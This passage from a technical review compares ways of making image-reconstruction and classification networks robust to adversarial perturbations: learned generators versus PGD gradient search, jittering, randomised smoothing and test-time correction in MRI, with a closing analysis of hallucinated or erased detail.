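- The gradient-fed generator also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss, which describes how a small change to each pixel would affect that loss. Computing it takes an extra forward and backward pass through the classifier.
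- The two-step generator is the gradient-fed generator run twice with the same weights. Between the runs, the program computes a new gradient at the perturbed image, and the second run corrects the perturbation. This imitates two steps of PGD, with a learned rule in place of the fixed one.

The generator of Raj and colleagues corresponds to the image-only design, because its only input is the measurements y.

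On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues used a wide 34-layer classifier and let the adversary change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attacked the finished classifiers with PGD, repeated each attack five times and reported the worst result.

| Classifier trained against | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy, 20 steps | Attacked accuracy, 100 steps | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
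| Gradient search | 87.30% | 47.04% | not reported | 1,311 |
| Image-only generator | 94.53% | 0.01% | not reported | 294 |
| Gradient-fed generator | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 618 |
| Two-step generator | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 805 |

The image-only generator gave no protection. A generator that also took the gradient as input beat the gradient search by four points in less than half the time, but lost about one and a half points of clean accuracy.

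Jiang and colleagues took the accuracies for gradient search on CIFAR-10 from Mądry and colleagues, so differences in the training schedule could account for part of the gap. But the advantage doesn't depend on those figures, because the generators also did better under attack on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where Jiang and colleagues trained the baseline themselves. Accuracy under a 20-step attack was 23.75% for the gradient search, 28.67% for the gradient-fed generator and 31.03% for the two-step version. Clean accuracy was 62.68%, 62.18% and 60.95%, respectively.

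The two-step generator also produced strong attacks. It cut the accuracy of the classifier trained against it to 52.71%, almost as low as 100-step PGD did.

### An image-only generator that worked

Wang and Yu also trained classifiers against a generator that receives only the image, and theirs became much more robust. They attacked with ten steps of PGD:

| Data and classifier | Gradient search: clean | Gradient search: attacked | Generator: clean | Generator: attacked |
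|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.70% | 92.92% | 99.32% | 87.09% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 75.30% | 41.16% | 91.08% | 44.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ten times as wide | 83.50% | 60.15% | 91.32% | 49.55% |
| CIFAR-100, ten times as wide | 66.68% | 38.36% | 80.21% | 30.27% |

The second row is the only one where the generator gives higher accuracy under attack, and that result is doubtful. Wang and Yu write that gradient search gave the best accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, but their table shows the generator three points ahead. In a later experiment, a classifier trained against what appears to be the same generator architecture reached only 33.38%. The choice of training run or settings may therefore change accuracy by more than three points.

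Even if the table is right, the lead may be due to the classifier's small size. Wang and Yu suggest that a network of limited capacity can't easily fit both clean images and the very hard examples that PGD produces. With ten times as many filters per layer, the classifier trained by gradient search gained 19 points under attack and moved well ahead.

The gap in clean accuracy is larger and more consistent, at 8 to 16 points on the colour photographs. Part of it may come from the loss, because Wang and Yu's loss for the generator weights clean and perturbed images equally, while their formula for standard adversarial training includes only perturbed ones. If they trained the baseline with that formula, adding a term for clean images would narrow the gap.

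A further experiment casts doubt on how well the generator worked as a training adversary. Wang and Yu froze the finished CIFAR-10 classifiers and trained new generators to attack them. A new generator of the wide type cut the accuracy of the generator-trained classifier from 91.08% to 53.68%. A generator of the same type cut the accuracy of the classifier trained by gradient search only from 75.30% to 71.26%. Training by gradient search had thus protected the classifier against new generators, while training against a generator had left it vulnerable to them.

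Wang and Yu were mainly interested in attackers who don't know the classifier's parameters. They imitated such attackers by computing perturbations for a separately trained classifier and applying them to the one under test. With perturbations from an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the generator-trained classifier was 79.48% accurate and the search-trained one 74.23%. This test is arguably closer to ordinary scanner faults, which nobody designs to exploit a particular network. But compared with clean images, the generator-trained classifier lost almost 12 points and the search-trained one only one, so the generator-trained classifier's higher score comes from its higher clean accuracy.

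### Why the two papers disagree

The most likely explanation is how often each group updated the generator. Wang and Yu updated it five times on every mini-batch, while Jiang and colleagues appear to have updated each network only once. Jiang and colleagues report that training with the image-only generator was unstable, and they blame the missing gradient.

The two explanations are compatible, because an image-only generator lags behind the classifier when it is updated too rarely, while one that receives gradients gets up-to-date information about the classifier with every image. Training Jiang and colleagues' image-only generator with five steps per mini-batch would be an easy way to test this, but neither paper includes that experiment.

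Classifier size cannot explain the disagreement, because Wang and Yu's generator also gave substantial protection to the wide network. The strength of the attack probably explains only a little. The accuracy of Wang and Yu's standard-width classifier falls from 72.81% under one gradient step to 44.28% under ten. More steps might well lower it further, but a further loss of 44 points would be surprising, because Jiang and colleagues' classifiers trained with gradient search lost only two to four points when the attack increased from 20 steps to 100.

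Testing with more varied attacks could still change the ranking. Jiang and colleagues tried a faster gradient-fed generator that shrinks the image internally. The resulting classifier scored 53.02% against 20 steps of PGD, slightly better than with the full generator. Testing with PGD alone would have missed its weakness against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which optimises a different objective. Against that attack it scored 42.72%, compared with 53.5% with the full generator.

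*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack to catch such cases. It combines two other kinds of attack with two versions of PGD that need no manual tuning, and counts an image as safe only if the classifier withstands all four. Some of these attacks fail badly on particular classifiers, but in the paper's tests at least one always worked well. There appear to be no AutoAttack results for Wang and Yu's or Jiang and colleagues' classifiers, so their attacked accuracies are best read as upper limits.

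### What each method costs

A generator saves less computation than one might expect, because every update of G also needs a forward and backward pass through the reconstruction network f. With the loss of Raj and colleagues, the number of such passes for each training image is:

| Method | To find the perturbation or update G | To train f on clean and perturbed data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with one step | 1 | 2 | 3 |
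| Search with ten steps | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| G with one update | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| G with five updates | 5 | 2 | 7 |

These counts leave out the computation inside G. A generator with one update per image therefore takes at least as much computation as a one-step search, and a generator with five updates at least as much as a five-step search. On MNIST, Wang and Yu took 25 generator steps for every classifier update, while their gradient search took ten. The generator needed more than twice as many passes through the classifier, and the resulting classifier was less robust.

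Ordinary training took Jiang and colleagues 107 seconds per epoch, and each of the ten search steps added about 120 seconds. At that rate, the image-only generator takes as much time as one or two search steps, the gradient-fed generator as much as four, and the two-step version as much as six. The gradient-fed generator beat a ten-step search on that classifier, but they did not train classifiers with searches as short as these, so it is unclear how much of the time saving one could get by simply searching less.

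The most common shortcut in imaging is a single gradient step, which Wattad and colleagues used to change the sampling pattern. This step adds one pass and needs no second network.

### Why reconstruction may behave differently

These are results about classifiers, and there are reasons to expect both methods to behave differently in reconstruction.

A perturbation that moves an image 95% of the way to a classifier's decision boundary does not change the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. Reconstruction error, in contrast, grows smoothly with the perturbation. If f is linear and reconstructs clean measurements perfectly, a full-length perturbation 25° away from the worst direction still causes at least 82% of the largest possible squared error (cos² 25° ≈ 0.82). A mediocre generator could therefore be more useful for training a reconstruction network than for training a classifier.

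The worst directions may also be easier to learn. When A is ill-conditioned, it records the same patterns faintly in every image, so G can learn to attack them without taking a gradient as input. A deep f complicates this, because the directions it amplifies most can change from image to image.

On the other hand, G lacks information that matters more in reconstruction. A classifier's generator can usually work out the correct class from the image, but the measurements y don't determine the true image x. A gradient would supply some of what is missing. At δ = 0, the gradient of the squared error is

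2Jᵀ(f(y) − x)

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at y. The factor f(y) − x is the current error, so a gradient-fed G would receive information about how f is already wrong for this particular image. Raj and colleagues did not try this. Anyone who does should compute the gradient at a small random perturbation, since it vanishes at δ = 0 wherever f reconstructs the image perfectly.

Ill-conditioning makes the search easier too. Take the two-pixel matrix A = diag(1, 0.1) with its exact inverse and a budget of ε = 0.2, and start the search at δ = (0.01, 0.01):

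1. The gradient is (0.02, 2), which points almost entirely towards the faint pixel.
2. A step of length 0.2 in that direction leads to about (0.012, 0.21).
3. Scaling the result back to length 0.2 gives about (0.011, 0.1997).

After one step, the squared error is 3.99, close to the maximum of 4. In a linear network, each step multiplies the gradient by the squared gains of f, so directions with large gains soon dominate. Deep networks generally need more steps because their gradient changes as δ grows. But the matrices that make an adversary worthwhile may also make a short search effective, which would weaken the main argument for G.

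### Gradient-based training in image restoration

Some groups have trained reconstruction and restoration networks with gradient-based adversaries. Their results don't cover generators, but they show what to expect from a gradient search for each image.

*SGD Jittering* (Guan and Davenport, 2024) compared training methods for one type of network, which alternates between fitting the measurements and applying a learned correction. The tests covered single-coil knee MRI with a quarter of the usual data, and seismic deconvolution, which recovers the boundaries between layers of rock from recorded echoes. *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration* (Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that sharpen blurred photographs. They perturbed half of each training batch with a single gradient step, then attacked the trained networks with 20 steps of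 PGD.

The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, first for ordinary training and then for adversarial training.

| Task and network | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 28.21 → 27.68 | 25.68 → 27.17 |
| Seismic deconvolution | 34.64 → 33.50 | 28.85 → 30.27 |
| Deblurring, Restormer | 31.99 → 30.25 | 7.58 → 21.58 |
| Deblurring, Baseline | 32.48 → 30.37 | 7.85 → 12.24 |
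| Deblurring, NAFNet | 32.87 → 29.91 | 5.95 → 12.73 |

Adversarial training lowered quality on clean inputs every time. The loss of 0.53 dB in MRI means about 13% more squared error, and the loss of almost 3 dB for NAFNet means nearly double the squared error. Under attack, adversarial training reduced squared error by about 29% in MRI and by 96% for Restormer. The attacks differ in size and type, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

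The loss in quality can be much greater on unfamiliar images. Guan and Davenport also tested their MRI networks on knee scans with giant cell tumours, which the training data lacked, and found that adversarial training lowered quality from 29.92 to 27.74 dB, which means about 65% more squared error. In the seismic test, the adversarially trained network missed a thin, low-contrast layer that had been added, probably because it treated the layer as noise.

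Guan and Davenport's explanation resembles the earlier objection to keeping x as the target when the adversary changes the image. If A is invertible and the measurements are noiseless, y + e is also the correct measurement of another image, x + A⁻¹e, so the network learns to ignore a difference that may be real. This argument applies equally to perturbations from a generator, because it depends on the training target and not on the method for finding e. If training against a generator reduces clean accuracy less than training against a gradient search, the generator may simply be a weaker adversary.

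Robustness also depends on the network's design. Restormer and two networks derived from it, Baseline and NAFNet, all perform well on clean photographs, but only Restormer became fairly robust. Agnihotri and colleagues suspect that the two simplified designs lost something important, perhaps capacity or a form of attention. After adversarial training, an intermediate design they built with ReLU functions reached 21.84 dB under the same attack, slightly better than Restormer. *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring* (2022) also reports that two deblurring methods differ in robustness, although both use noise in training. Any comparison of G with a gradient search should therefore cover more than one design of f.

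One-step training also leaves networks vulnerable to longer attacks. The adversarially trained Restormer scored 24.50 dB after five attack steps, 23.50 dB after ten and 21.58 dB after 20. Quality was still falling at 20 steps, so 21.58 dB overstates its worst-case performance.

An adversary can also look for specific failures, such as omitted detail, that the average error used to train G does not target directly. *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (2020) uses an attack to find small artificial features that the network reconstructs badly, then trains the network to reconstruct them better. To test whether this also helps with real anatomy, the study uses a separate classifier to check whether small real features survive in the reconstructed knee scans.

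### A theory for unfolding networks

A network can withstand perturbations of its training images and still fail on perturbed new ones. *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks* (Kouni, 2025) puts an upper bound on the gap between training and test error under attack for an unfolding network, in which each layer imitates one step of an iterative reconstruction algorithm. In both training and testing, the adversary uses one gradient step to choose a perturbation of the measurements with Euclidean norm at most ε.

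With high probability, the gap between the attacked errors on training and new images grows no faster than roughly

√(N L log(1 + ε) / s)

L is the number of layers, s is the number of training examples, and N is the number of patterns in a learned transform that represents each image with few large coefficients. Four times as many training images would halve the limit. Earlier bounds for general networks grow in proportion to ε and can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so this limit is much tighter for deep networks.

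Kouni tested the theory on small greyscale images, using a random measurement matrix with a quarter as many measurements as pixels. According to the formula, raising ε from 0.01 to 1 should increase the gap about eightfold. In a ten-layer network, the gap grew about sixfold on CIFAR-10 and about 27-fold on photographs of house numbers. The formula omits constants and other terms, so it is only a rough guide to how fast the gap grows.

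The gap was also tiny, about 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with an attacked error of 0.034 on new images. Nearly all of the error was therefore already present on the training images, and the theory does not limit that part. The theory also offers little help in choosing N, because a larger N raises the theoretical limit but lowered both the clean and the attacked error in the experiments.

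The proof does not cover a learned generator. It relies on perturbations that follow from f by a fixed rule, whereas G has its own parameters and learns them from the same images. The proof also does not cover ten-step PGD, although Kouni's experiments with ten steps gave similar results to those with one.

### When to use which

For most projects, a gradient search with a few steps is the better starting point because it always uses the current f and there is no second network to keep in balance. To choose the number of steps, one can occasionally run a much longer search on a sample of training images. If the longer search causes much more error, training needs more steps.

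The search is particularly convenient for large scans because it needs no additional weights. Each search could start from the last perturbation found for the same scan, and so might need fewer steps. Storing these perturbations for the 884 CT scans used by Raj and colleagues would take about 350 megabytes, while training even a generator with narrow inner layers would take several gigabytes.

A generator G is useful when a short search misses much of the damage that a long one finds, and a long search on every image would take too much time. It also helps if G is small compared with f, so that running it adds little time. The results of Jiang and colleagues favour giving G the gradient as well as the measurements. A useful check before relying on G is to compare the error it causes with the error a long search causes on the same images. If G causes much less error even after several updates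 per mini-batch, training with it saves time but makes the network less robust than training with the long search would.

A generator is also useful when realistic damage is hard to describe with a formula. It can be combined with a gradient search, as in Goswami and Rajagopalan's face super-resolution method.

If clean accuracy matters most, reducing the budget or the weight on the perturbed error is a more direct remedy than switching adversaries. If even a few extra passes through f are too many, jittering is an option, since Krainovic and colleagues found that it takes about as much compute as ordinary training.

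## Using random noise, smoothing or test-time correction instead

Using either a generator or a gradient search as the adversary makes training slower and harder to run. Three other methods might make the adversary unnecessary. Jittering adds random noise to the training measurements. Randomised smoothing averages a network's output over several noisy copies of its input. Test-time correction leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the measurements of each new scan.

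### Why random noise can stand in for an adversary

Jittering replaces the worst-case perturbation δ with Gaussian noise w, which changes every time training uses an example:

min over θ of E ‖f(y + w; θ) − x‖²

This looks too weak, because random noise rarely hits the worst direction. But training averages over many draws. If J is the matrix of derivatives of f at y, and w has variance σ_w² in each reading, then for small noise

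E ‖f(y + w) − x‖² ≈ ‖f(y) − x‖² + σ_w²‖J‖_F²

The last term is the sum of the squared gains of f in all directions. Jittering therefore lowers all the gains, including the largest and some that are harmless.

### Denoising, where the two methods agree

Krainovic and colleagues proved that jittering and adversarial training lead to the same reconstruction in one denoising setting, where A is the identity and y = x + v. The images have Gaussian coordinates in a d-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional image space, f is linear, and each image gets its own worst perturbation. The result becomes exact as d goes to infinity.

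The best f projects y onto the subspace and multiplies the result by a shrinkage factor α. Let the images have an average squared length of 1, and let s² be the effective noise energy, meaning the part of the sensor noise that falls inside the subspace. Before any attack, f has lost a fraction 1 − α of the signal and kept noise of length αs, so the error has length

L = √((1 − α)² + α²s²)

A perturbation of length ε shrinks to αε on its way through f. It does most damage when it points along the error that is already there, because the two lengths then add up:

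worst-case error = (L + αε)²

For ε below 1, the α that makes this smallest is

α = [1 − εs/√(1 + s² − ε²)] / (1 + s²)

and the clean error is s²/(1 + s² − ε²).

With s² = 0.16 and ε = 0.5, α = (1 − 0.2/0.954)/1.16 = 0.68, compared with 1/1.16 = 0.86 for ordinary training. The clean error rises from 0.138 to 0.176, or by about 27%, and the worst-case error falls from 0.644 to 0.578, or by about 10%. Other budgets give:

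| ε | α | Clean error | Worst-case error | Worst-case error, ordinary training | Matching jitter energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.146 | 0.333 | 0.344 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.176 | 0.578 | 0.644 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.268 | 0.834 | 1.036 | 0.74 |

When the perturbation budget ε is small, robust training helps very little because an ordinary denoiser is already fairly stable. Once ε reaches 1, the perturbation can cancel the whole signal, and the best denoiser f returns a blank image. The adversarially trained U-nets of Krainovic and colleagues also returned blank images at about ε = 1.

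The last column follows from the solution for jittering. Noise with energy j inside the subspace (j = dσ_w²) leads to

α = 1/(1 + s² + j)

so one can choose j to give any α that adversarial training would give. At ε = 0.5 the right value is 0.31, although the perturbation itself has an energy of only 0.25. Noise of energy 0.25 would be enough against a single perturbation shared by all images, which raises the average squared error by α²ε², just as noise does. The extra 0.06 makes up for the adversary's ability to line up each perturbation with the error in that image.

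Without sensor noise (s = 0), the formula gives α = 1 for every ε below 1. The worst-case error then has length (1 − α) + αε, which is smallest when f doesn't shrink the image. Ordinary training is therefore already as robust as possible, and the right amount of jitter is zero.

### Other measurement matrices

When A records some directions more faintly than others, jittering no longer gives the most robust f. Take a channel that A records with strength S, in which the images have variance 1, and let σ² be the variance of the sensor noise and jitter together. With gain q, the average squared error in this channel is

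(1 − qS)² + q²σ²

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives −S(1 − qS) + qσ² = 0, and hence

q = S/(S² + σ²)

For strong channels, the jittering gain is close to the exact inverse 1/S. It peaks at 1/(2σ), where S = σ, and falls towards zero as S decreases further. The clipped gains from the earlier theorem instead stay at a cap for weak channels.

The clipped gains are the best defence against a perturbation shared by all images. For perturbations made separately for each image, Krainovic and colleagues have a formula that they support with simulations but have not proved. Without sensor noise it simplifies to

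q = min(1/S, t²S)

where t is the largest gain the solution allows. The table compares the three rules, each set so that no direction can have a gain above 3.33.

| Strength S | Exact inverse | Clipped | Jittering (σ = 0.15) | Conjectured best for separate perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.83 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.33 | 3.20 | 2.22 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.33 | 3.08 | 1.11 |
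| 0.05 | 20 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3.33 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

Fading is therefore the right approach against the stronger adversary, which chooses a separate perturbation for each image. Each perturbation follows the error of its own image across many channels, so the gain in every channel adds to the error the adversary can cause. A shared perturbation is instead concentrated where the gain is largest, so smaller gains elsewhere add nothing to that error. Jittering differs from the conjectured optimum mainly by fading the weak channels too late, though it also shrinks the strong ones slightly.

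If all channels have the same strength, jittering is optimal again. Krainovic and colleagues also simulated a matrix whose channel strengths fall steadily towards zero. Jittering was then worse than adversarial training, but the gap was small compared with the error of ordinary training.

### Jittering deep networks

The same group trained U-nets on three tasks using ordinary training, jittering and adversarial training. For denoising and deconvolution (undoing a known blur), they used about 34,000 colour photographs of 128 × 128 pixels. For MRI, they used about 31,000 single-coil knee slices with a quarter of the k-space data.

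| Task | Largest squared budget, relative to the measurements | Ordinary training | Jittering compared with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 30% | fairly robust | equally robust |
| Knee MRI | 3% | sensitive | less robust |
| Deconvolution | 30% | sensitive | less robust |

Jittering still made the MRI and deconvolution networks much more robust than ordinary training did. In denoising, it had a lower clean error than adversarial training, and Krainovic and colleagues report that this advantage grew with the budget. The drawback is that jittering produces smoother images at large budgets, most noticeably in deconvolution.

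On colour denoising, ordinary training and jittering each took 3.0 GPU hours, and adversarial training with three search steps took 9.7. However, jittering needs the right noise level, which Krainovic and colleagues found by training networks at many levels and attacking each one. Training four networks this way takes longer than training one adversarially. The search saves time if one needs networks for several budgets, because the same set of jittered networks can be used for all of them.

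In denoising, the theorem can replace this search. Its predictions closely matched the best noise levels when the group set d to 32,000 for images of 49,152 values. Photographs don't really lie in a subspace, so d is only an approximation. There is no such formula for MRI or deconvolution.

Another option is to penalise ‖J‖_F² directly instead of adding noise. Computing the full matrix J would take one backward pass per pixel, so Krainovic and colleagues estimated ‖J‖_F² from a single random vector. The resulting denoisers were about as robust as jittered ones but less smooth, with slightly higher clean error. Training used 1.4 times as much memory and took four times as long per epoch. Weight decay, one of Raj and colleagues' baselines, is equivalent to jittering when f is linear, but it produced less robust and less accurate U-nets.

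Guan and Davenport add the noise during every iteration of their networks' reconstruction instead of once at the start. They prove that this makes the network more robust on average than ordinary training does. In their tests, it also gave cleaner reconstructions of data unlike the training set.

### A network that noise did not protect

Noise in training is no guarantee of robustness. *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring* tested four published deblurring networks, two of which had seen noisy inputs in training. The attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of the full range. On faces, the peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels were:

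| Network | Noise in training | Knows the blur | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPRNet | no | no | 26.81 | 11.29 |
| DeblurGANv2 | no | no | 27.13 | 5.65 |
| Deep Wiener network | yes | yes | 22.91 | 11.65 |
| Learned gradient descent | yes | yes | 26.98 | 24.13 |

The deep Wiener network, which applies a classical deblurring filter to learned features, did barely better than MPRNet. The learned gradient descent network lost less than 3 dB, but its test may have been easier, because the study computed the perturbations using 10 of the network's steps and then applied them to a version with 50 steps.

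The study compared finished networks rather than training the same network with and without noise, so it can't show how much the noise helped. Krainovic and colleagues point out that the deep Wiener network was trained with noise levels drawn from a fixed range, whereas they tuned theirs to the budget. The result also fits their finding that jittering falls short in deconvolution, so someone who relies on jittering should still run a worst-case search on the finished network.

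### Averaging over noisy copies

Jittering uses noise only in training. Randomised smoothing also uses it on every new scan, and replaces f with the average

g(y) = E[f(y + η)]

where η is Gaussian noise. In classification, this average comes with a guarantee that small changes to the input can't change the predicted class. Reconstruction benefits less. If f is linear, the noise averages out and g equals f, so smoothing does nothing about the gains of an ill-conditioned inverse.

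Li, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *SMUG*, found that smoothing a whole MRI network in this way was ineffective. Their alternative, smoothed unrolling, works on networks that repeat two steps, a learned denoiser D and a data-consistency step that brings the image back towards the measurements. They smooth only the denoiser, but do so in every repetition:

1. Add different random noise to several copies of the current image.
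2. Run D on each copy and average the results.
3. Apply the data-consistency step to the average.

D first learns to remove random noise from images. The complete network is then fine-tuned with an extra loss that keeps D's output on noisy intermediate images close to D's output on the true image.

Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)*, added a version with learned weights, because a plain average blurs fine structure. A small extra network gives each denoised copy a weight before the averaging. They also proved a limit on how far a perturbation can move the final image. The limit stays finite as the number of repetitions grows if the noise is strong enough:

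σ > Mα/√(2π)

Here M is twice the greatest length of any image D can output, and α is a constant that equals 1 when A has a null space. The condition then requires the noise in each pixel to be about 0.8 times the length of the entire image, which would hide the picture. For images of length 30 and noise of 0.01, the level the paper gives for smoothing a whole network, the limit grows about 2,400-fold with each repetition. The theorem is therefore of little use for practical networks, and the case for smoothing rests on the experiments.

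In those experiments, Liang and colleagues compared smoothing with adversarial training that used a 30-step search. On brain scans with a quarter of the data, plain smoothing was about as robust as adversarial training and lost much less accuracy on clean inputs. The weighted version was the most robust on average. On knee scans it beat adversarial training by more than 1 dB when the attack could change each k-space value by up to 2% of the largest one. Smoothing also did better at most sampling rates that differed from the training rate, although adversarial training did slightly better when half of k-space was available.

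The attack in these tests took only ten steps. Random copies make the gradient noisy, so an attack on a smoothed network needs more steps than one on an ordinary network, and it needs to average gradients over several noise draws. Without both changes, the comparison may favour smoothing.

Smoothing makes each scan slower to reconstruct. With ten copies and eight repetitions, D runs 80 times instead of eight. Liang and colleagues report about 25 seconds per scan, compared with nearly five minutes for a diffusion model they also tested.

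### Correcting the measurements of each scan

*Training-Free Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based MRI Reconstruction* (Saberi, Zhang and Akcakaya, 2025) describes another approach, which needs no training. The method checks the reconstruction for signs of a perturbation, then searches for a change to the input that removes them.

Their method relies on the parts of k-space that the scanner skipped. A network with data-consistency steps reproduces the recorded lines closely even when someone has perturbed them, so most of the damage appears in the skipped lines. The method makes this damage visible as follows:

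1. Reconstruct an image from the recorded lines.
2. Simulate a new scan of that image with a different set of lines, including some that the real scanner skipped.
3. Reconstruct a second image from the simulated scan.
4. Compute the second image's values on the originally recorded lines and compare them with the recorded data.

The two reconstructions agree well on a clean scan. On a perturbed scan, the damaged lines enter the second reconstruction and cause a mismatch. The method then runs PGD in reverse, changing the input by small gradient steps that reduce the mismatch while keeping the total change within a budget. Saberi and colleagues report that on clean scans the method stops after one step and leaves the input unchanged.

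They attacked networks for knee and brain MRI that received a quarter of the data. The peak signal-to-noise ratios under attack, in decibels, were:

| Method | Knee | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed unrolling | 28.22 | 29.67 |
| Adversarial training | 33.99 | 34.03 |
| Ordinary network with correction | 35.14 | 36.41 |
| Smoothed unrolling with correction | 34.85 | 34.67 |
| Adversarial training with correction | 36.57 | 35.63 |

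On knee images, correcting the input of an ordinary network left about 23% less squared error than adversarial training did, and on brain images it left 42% less. Combining the two methods reduced the error further on knee images, but correction alone did better on brain images.

In tests by Saberi and colleagues, smoothed unrolling did 4 to 6 dB worse than adversarial training, although Liang and colleagues had found it at least as robust. Liang and colleagues perturbed k-space values, while Saberi and colleagues perturbed the rough image that the network receives. The two studies also used different sampling patterns and denoisers. Each group's own method came out best in its own tests, so a group with no method in the comparison should confirm the rankings.

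The table's comparison of correction and adversarial training is also uneven, because the search against an adversarially trained network attacks the complete defence, while the search against the ordinary network ignored the correction that followed. Saberi and colleagues therefore designed a second attack that takes the correction into account, and they report that correction remains effective. That attack maximises the damage to the uncorrected image plus the mismatch the correction tries to reduce. It doesn't directly maximise the error of the final, corrected image, so the worst-case value of that error is uncertain until someone runs a search that does.

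The time per scan depends on the number of correction steps. When the scanner records a quarter of the lines, the method uses three simulated scans, so each step takes at least four reconstructions and a backward pass through each. Ten steps would take at least 40 reconstructions instead of one. If the size of the perturbation is unknown, the method also has to try several budgets and step sizes, starting from a large budget and reducing it.

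A later version, *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI*, applies the correction to impulse noise, brief spikes in the raw data that can cover the image with a herringbone pattern. This is a more practical test than a designed attack because such spikes occur in real scanners.

### What each option asks of the user

| Option | Retraining | Settings to choose | Extra work per scan |
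|---|---|---|---|
| Jittering | yes, at the cost of ordinary training for each noise level | noise level | none |
| Smoothed unrolling | yes, in two stages | noise level, number of copies, weight of the stability loss | one denoiser run per copy in every repetition |
| Test-time correction | no | budget and step size, or a search for both | several reconstructions and gradients per step |

Jittering is the easiest of these methods to add to an existing training program and is a sensible first choice for anyone who can retrain the network. If A is ill-conditioned, training one network adversarially as well is worthwhile, because comparing the two shows how much less robust the jittered network is.

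Smoothed unrolling suits only networks with a separate denoiser, and only where a delay of some seconds per scan is acceptable. Test-time correction is attractive when retraining is impossible, for example because the training data are gone. But it needs gradients through the network, the sampling pattern and the sensitivity of each receiver coil. Saberi and colleagues note that commercial MRI reconstruction software is closed, so in practice a hospital would need the manufacturer to build in the correction.

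## Judging the risk of hallucinated detail

If small perturbations can make a reconstruction network f add false anatomy, training f to withstand them might also make it hallucinate less. Buğday and colleagues suggest this after attacking MRI networks. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, also links hallucination to instability. A network that responds less to perturbations should add fewer false details in response to them. But f can also add false details to unperturbed scans, and robust training can make it erase real ones.

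### False details that need no perturbation

In Raj and colleagues' tests, at least 87% of the image dimensions lay in the null space for MNIST (684 of 784), and almost 92% for CelebA (11,288 of 12,288). Changing the measurements cannot show whether the network filled in these dimensions correctly.

A stable network can still hallucinate detail. For example, if a scanner records only the first of two pixels, and the two are almost always equal in the training images, the network learns f(y) = (y, y), where y is the recorded value. For a patient whose true image is (1, 0), it returns (1, 1). This f is stable because it amplifies perturbations by a factor of only √2. Adding a perturbation of 0.1 to the measurement raises the squared error from 1 to 0.1² + 1.1² = 1.22, so most of the error was there before the attack.

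Adversarial training penalises false details in the null space only on average. The loss compares the output with the whole true image, but many images share the same measurements, and the f with the lowest squared error on clean data returns their mean. If 99% of those images contain a structure, the mean shows it at 99% of its strength, even for patients who lack it. A lesion present in 1% of them appears at 1% of its strength, so it effectively disappears. An adversary that changes only the measurements gives f no information about which patients are the exceptions.

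### When a real detail looks like a disturbance

Robust training causes a further problem for details that the scanner records faintly. Let d be a real detail, such as a small lesion, that changes the noiseless measurements by no more than the budget, so ‖Ad‖ ≤ ε. The same measurements, Ax + Ad, can then arise in two ways:

- The patient has the lesion, so the true image is x + d, and nothing disturbs the scan.
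- The patient is healthy, so the true image is x, and an adversary adds the perturbation δ = Ad.

The network returns the same image z in both cases. By the triangle inequality, the distances from z to the two true images add up to at least ‖d‖, so z is at least ‖d‖/2 away from one of them. For the healthy patient, the distance from z to the true image is an error caused by a permitted perturbation. For the patient with the lesion, it is the clean error, which can't exceed the worst-case error because the budget also permits δ = 0. The worst-case error, measured as a distance, is therefore at least ‖d‖/2 for one of the two images.

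Like the null-space bound, this bound applies to every reconstruction method. It also extends to details d with ‖Ad‖ up to 2ε, because perturbations within the budget can make the scans with and without the detail identical.

How much this matters depends on which details fall within 2ε. Raj and colleagues' random matrix for digits preserves lengths on average, so at ε = 2 the argument typically covers details up to length 4. Changing one pixel from background to full ink has length 2, and changing four pixels this way, a small part of a digit, has length 4.

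In MRI the affected details can matter for a diagnosis. In a 320 × 320 pixel image, a 10 × 10 pixel lesion whose contrast equals the image's root-mean-square brightness has a length (Euclidean norm) of √(100/102,400), or about 3%, of the image's length. Scanners usually record the strong low frequencies, so the measurements are nearly as long as the image. A budget of 2.5% of the measurements' length therefore covers details of up to 5% of the image's length, including this lesion. At Krainovic and colleagues' largest budget, about 17%, a feature of the same contrast could fill 12% of the image.

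An adversary looks for the most damaging perturbation and will rarely choose exactly Ad, so the harm in practice may be smaller than this worst case. But Guan and Davenport's seismic network missed a thin rock layer after adversarial training, which fits the argument.

### Accurate, stable networks can transfer details

Gottschling and colleagues prove that a network can copy a detail from one image to another because it is accurate. They assume that f reconstructs x + d to within a small distance τ, that the detail changes the measurements by at most τ, and that f amplifies any change in the measurements by at most a factor L. Then, for every disturbance e of length at most τ,

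f(Ax + e) = x + d + z, with ‖z‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)τ

This means f adds d to an image that lacks it. The proof is that the inputs Ax + e and A(x + d) differ by at most 2τ, so the outputs differ by at most 2Lτ, and the error of f on x + d adds at most another τ.

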